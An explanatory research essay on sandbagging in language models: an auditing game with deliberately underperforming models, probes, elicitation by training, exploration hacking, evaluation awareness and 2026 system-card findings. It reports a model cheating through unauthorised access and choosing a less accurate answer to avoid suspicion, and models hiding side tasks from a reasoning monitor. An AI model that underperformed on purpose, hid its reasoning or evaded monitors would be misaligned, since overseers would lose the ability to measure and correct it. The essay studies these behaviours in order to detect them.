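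The blue team had the models' weights and test transcripts, and could change any input. It could also compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that the team knew to be honest. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase, without training, and 80 for the second, in which it could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. To win, it had to be at least 90 percent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50 percent confident that each benign model was. It also needed clear evidence for every accusation.

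| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because of the rules for winning.

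The team had caught one of two sandbaggers in an easier practice game by reading transcripts, but this method failed with Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. Trying different prompts misled the team even more. They expected a sandbagging model to improve unusually sharply under some prompts, but benign models often improved as much as Cedar or more, even when the added text was irrelevant. The placebo in the program-repair experiment had a similar effect.

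Deception probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the scores. The probes for Oak did not work at all. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes similar problems elsewhere, with probes that behave differently across models and transfer poorly between kinds of deception.

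The most successful method was to train each model on one correct demonstration from the test and then rerun the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, which changed the team's mind. They rose above what Cedar achieved with its trigger, though the team could not know this without the trigger. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

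### Why an improvement does not prove concealment

Training also improved models that were not sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions after training on one demonstration, so the blue team continued to suspect it. The trusted Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions. Either earlier tests had not brought out these models' full ability, or the models learned something from the example, such as how to lay out an answer. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100 percent after training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

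The amount a model improves with training doesn't reliably show how much ability it was hiding. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking tasks from training, but its trigger raised its score by only 13, so about 22 points of the gain probably had another cause.

The team's expectations also produced false alarms. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of that size to be more capable, so it was suspicious of ordinary weaknesses, such as repeating a command that had already failed. An automated analyst flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 percent as suspicious because it was so close to 50.

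False alarms would matter more in practice, because two of the five models in the game were sandbagging and the real proportion is probably lower. Suppose that 5 percent of tested models sandbag, and that one demonstration noticeably improves 90 percent of sandbaggers and 30 percent of honest models. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a model which improves is a sandbagger is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.045 / 0.33 ≈ 14 percent

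About six of every seven models that improve would be honest.

We can't estimate real values for this formula from the game, because it had one blue team and only ten models, including those in the practice game. The red team also tried to cause false alarms. In the practice game, where benign models had no quirks, the blue team accused none of them. But even without an opponent, evaluators would encounter honest models that hadn't been fully elicited, and Taylor and colleagues think the blue team would have done better if someone had fully elicited the benign models beforehand.

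Psychologists can avoid this comparison when they test whether someone is faking poor memory. A person who does not know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score near chance, so a person who scores far below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them. Cacioli tried this on three small models, telling them to underperform on questions with ten options. Their accuracy did not fall significantly below 10 percent, the chance level, in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. Two models mostly ignored the instruction, and the third favoured options in the middle of the list whether or not they were right. Larger models might behave differently, but a score above chance does not show that a model was trying.

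### Removing sandbagging by training

Training on demonstrations has a great advantage over detection because an evaluator does not need to know why the original score was low. The same training may fix the problem whether the model was satisficing, hiding its ability or confused about the format. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from dangerous-capability tests before trusting the scores. They still want better detection, because a model that hides its abilities is a problem even after someone has measured them.

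The training has to match the test closely. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking tasks by 17 points, but Oak, which underperformed only on hacking, gained almost nothing on those tasks from training on other subjects. Training to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve any of the five models.

Matching demonstrations are not always available. Nobody can write out the single correct way to do an open-ended research project. Demonstrations from another model may also disrupt the style of reasoning that a model has learned. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it needs a reliable way to judge results and at least some good attempts to reward. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

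1 − (1 − p)^n

In ten attempts, an honest model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success for training to reinforce. A model that deliberately limits itself to one success in a thousand attempts has a 1 percent chance, so training would almost never have a success to reinforce. Researchers call this deliberate holding back exploration hacking.

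A model could also do the opposite, performing well when it suspects it is in training so that the training doesn't change its aims, then underperforming elsewhere. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a "goal-guarding" evaluation, which looks for models that protect their goals from training. Cedar and Oak had no such aims, since the red team had only trained them to do worse under certain conditions. If a model reasons about why it should hide an ability, that ability may be harder to elicit, but the model may also be easier to catch if it writes its reasoning down.

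Outside evaluators often cannot train the model, so they can change only the test. For example, METR based its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on access through an online service and some information from Anthropic.

### Four changes, made one at a time

Satisficing and sandbagging predict different responses to four changes in a test.

| Change | If the agent is satisficing | If the agent is sandbagging |
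|---|---|---|
| A higher enforced cap | Gain, if the agent knew of the old cap or was reaching it | No gain |
| A larger stated budget | Gain | No gain |
| A statement that a high score is achievable | Gain | No gain |
| A high score no longer leads to something the agent would avoid | No gain | Gain |

The first three changes can raise the standard at which a satisficing agent stops. A bigger budget suggests that the user wants more work, and an assurance of success makes a middling score look poor, as it may have done for Fulcrum's agents. Only the fourth change removes a sandbagging agent's reason for holding its score down. An agent that lacks the ability should gain from none of the changes, and one that keeps hitting a cap it does not know about should gain only from the first.

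Suppose two agents each work on 200 faulty programs. A note among the files says that any model that fixes more than half of the programs will lose access to the company's code. Both agents fix 40 percent, and the evaluator then repeats the test with each change in turn. The percentages below are invented.

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 40 | 40 |
| Cap doubled | 43 | 41 |
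| Stated budget doubled | 54 | 42 |
| Agent told that 90 percent is achievable | 61 | 39 |
| Note says that a high score will not affect access | 42 | 72 |

With 200 programs per condition, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 10 points. Agent A's gains of 14 and 21 points and agent B's gain of 32 are therefore probably real, but the other differences could be due to chance. Agent A looks like a satisficer and agent B like a sandbagger.

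Agent B's motive is still uncertain. It might have read the original note as a hint that the company wanted a low score and tried to comply. Experiments that change the consequences of a high score often make this problem worse by also telling the model what to do. The prompt in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) threatens the model with deletion if it shows dangerous knowledge, but also says that the model can answer incorrectly and supplies a wrong answer. *Propensities Please* (2026) tells the model that a high score will lead to its modification and that it should covertly underperform. Both prompts suit their studies' purposes, but under either one the model could score lower only because it followed instructions.

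A study described in *Lessons from a Chimp* comes closer to the fourth change. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, and in one version they added that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model did worse in that version and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers gave it the goal, but nothing in the description suggests that the prompt told it to underperform.

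### How the four changes can mislead

The fourth change works only if the model believes the new note. A model that recognises an evaluation may assume that a high score will have consequences regardless of the note, and keep its score low in all five conditions. Its results would then look like those of a model that lacks the ability, so unchanged scores cannot rule out sandbagging.

Recent models recognise tests, often without writing it down. Anthropic found signs of this in 7.6 percent of Mythos Preview's turns in a set of simulated scenarios, mostly in the model's activations rather than its text. For Mythos 5.2, it used a different measure and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness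 changes the model's behaviour.

A budget can also give a sandbagging model an excuse for a poor result. That result looks plausible when the stated budget is 20,000 tokens but suspicious when it is 2 million, so a model that wants to avoid suspicion might raise its score as the budget grows. Its score would then rise under the second change, making it look like a satisficer. The third change carries the same risk, because a low score looks more suspicious once the evaluator has said that a high one is achievable.

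Mythos Preview has lowered its score to avoid suspicion at least once. In one test, it found the correct answers through access it was not supposed to have, then considered several submissions based on them. It rejected the one with almost no error because that "would look suspicious" and submitted a less accurate one. Anthropic points out that the model was trying to hide cheating rather than ability, so this is not a typical case of sandbagging. But a model could use the same reasoning to choose a score that fits its effort budget.

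The note about consequences may itself put pressure on the agent. If the agent reads that it could lose its access, it might work worse without doing so strategically, and recover when the threat is removed. Evidence for this is limited. Deaconu and colleagues found that a threatening prompt slightly lowered code quality, but when Cacioli told small models that they were taking a high-stakes test under close scrutiny, their average accuracy changed by only about 0.1 points.

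An evaluator can test whether pressure lowered the score by using another note, which says that the agent will lose its access whatever it scores. This keeps the threat but removes the reason to score low. If agent B repaired about 70 percent of the programs with this note too, pressure could not explain its original 40 percent. If it still repaired only 40 percent, pressure would be a more likely explanation than sandbagging.

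The method also needs a trustworthy score. When a model reviews code for security flaws, the overseer may not know how many flaws there are, so a careless review can look the same as a thorough one. Planting known flaws would let the overseer count how many the model finds, at least for flaws of that kind.

### Sandbagging tests in 2026 system cards

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Mythos Preview by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts with the most suspicious scores and found one possible case, in which the model submitted a deliberately less accurate answer.

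Several of the other flagged transcripts were false alarms. In four, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted an honest answer with a lower score. In another four, the instructions allowed only certain improvements to a program, and the model made only those, even though it repeatedly received automated prompts to try harder. A measure that treats every avoidably low score as sandbagging would misclassify these transcripts.

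The test used transcripts from existing runs and did not vary the effort setting or the budget. A grader can also find only what appears in the transcript, which is the weakness that Cedar exposed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging, but such monitoring does not vary effort or budget either. These results come from one developer, so someone else may have run a test that varies them.

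Anthropic did vary the thinking budget in a related test, which measured how well models can hide an action rather than an ability. Each agent had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. With larger budgets, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the side task more often but mentioned it in its reasoning nearly every time, and at maximum effort it never succeeded undetected. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in roughly 4 to 5 percent of attempts because its written reasoning stayed on the ordinary task. Raising the effort setting might therefore help a monitor catch sandbagging in a model like Opus 4.6, since there would be more reasoning to read, but it would be less likely to help with a model like Mythos Preview.
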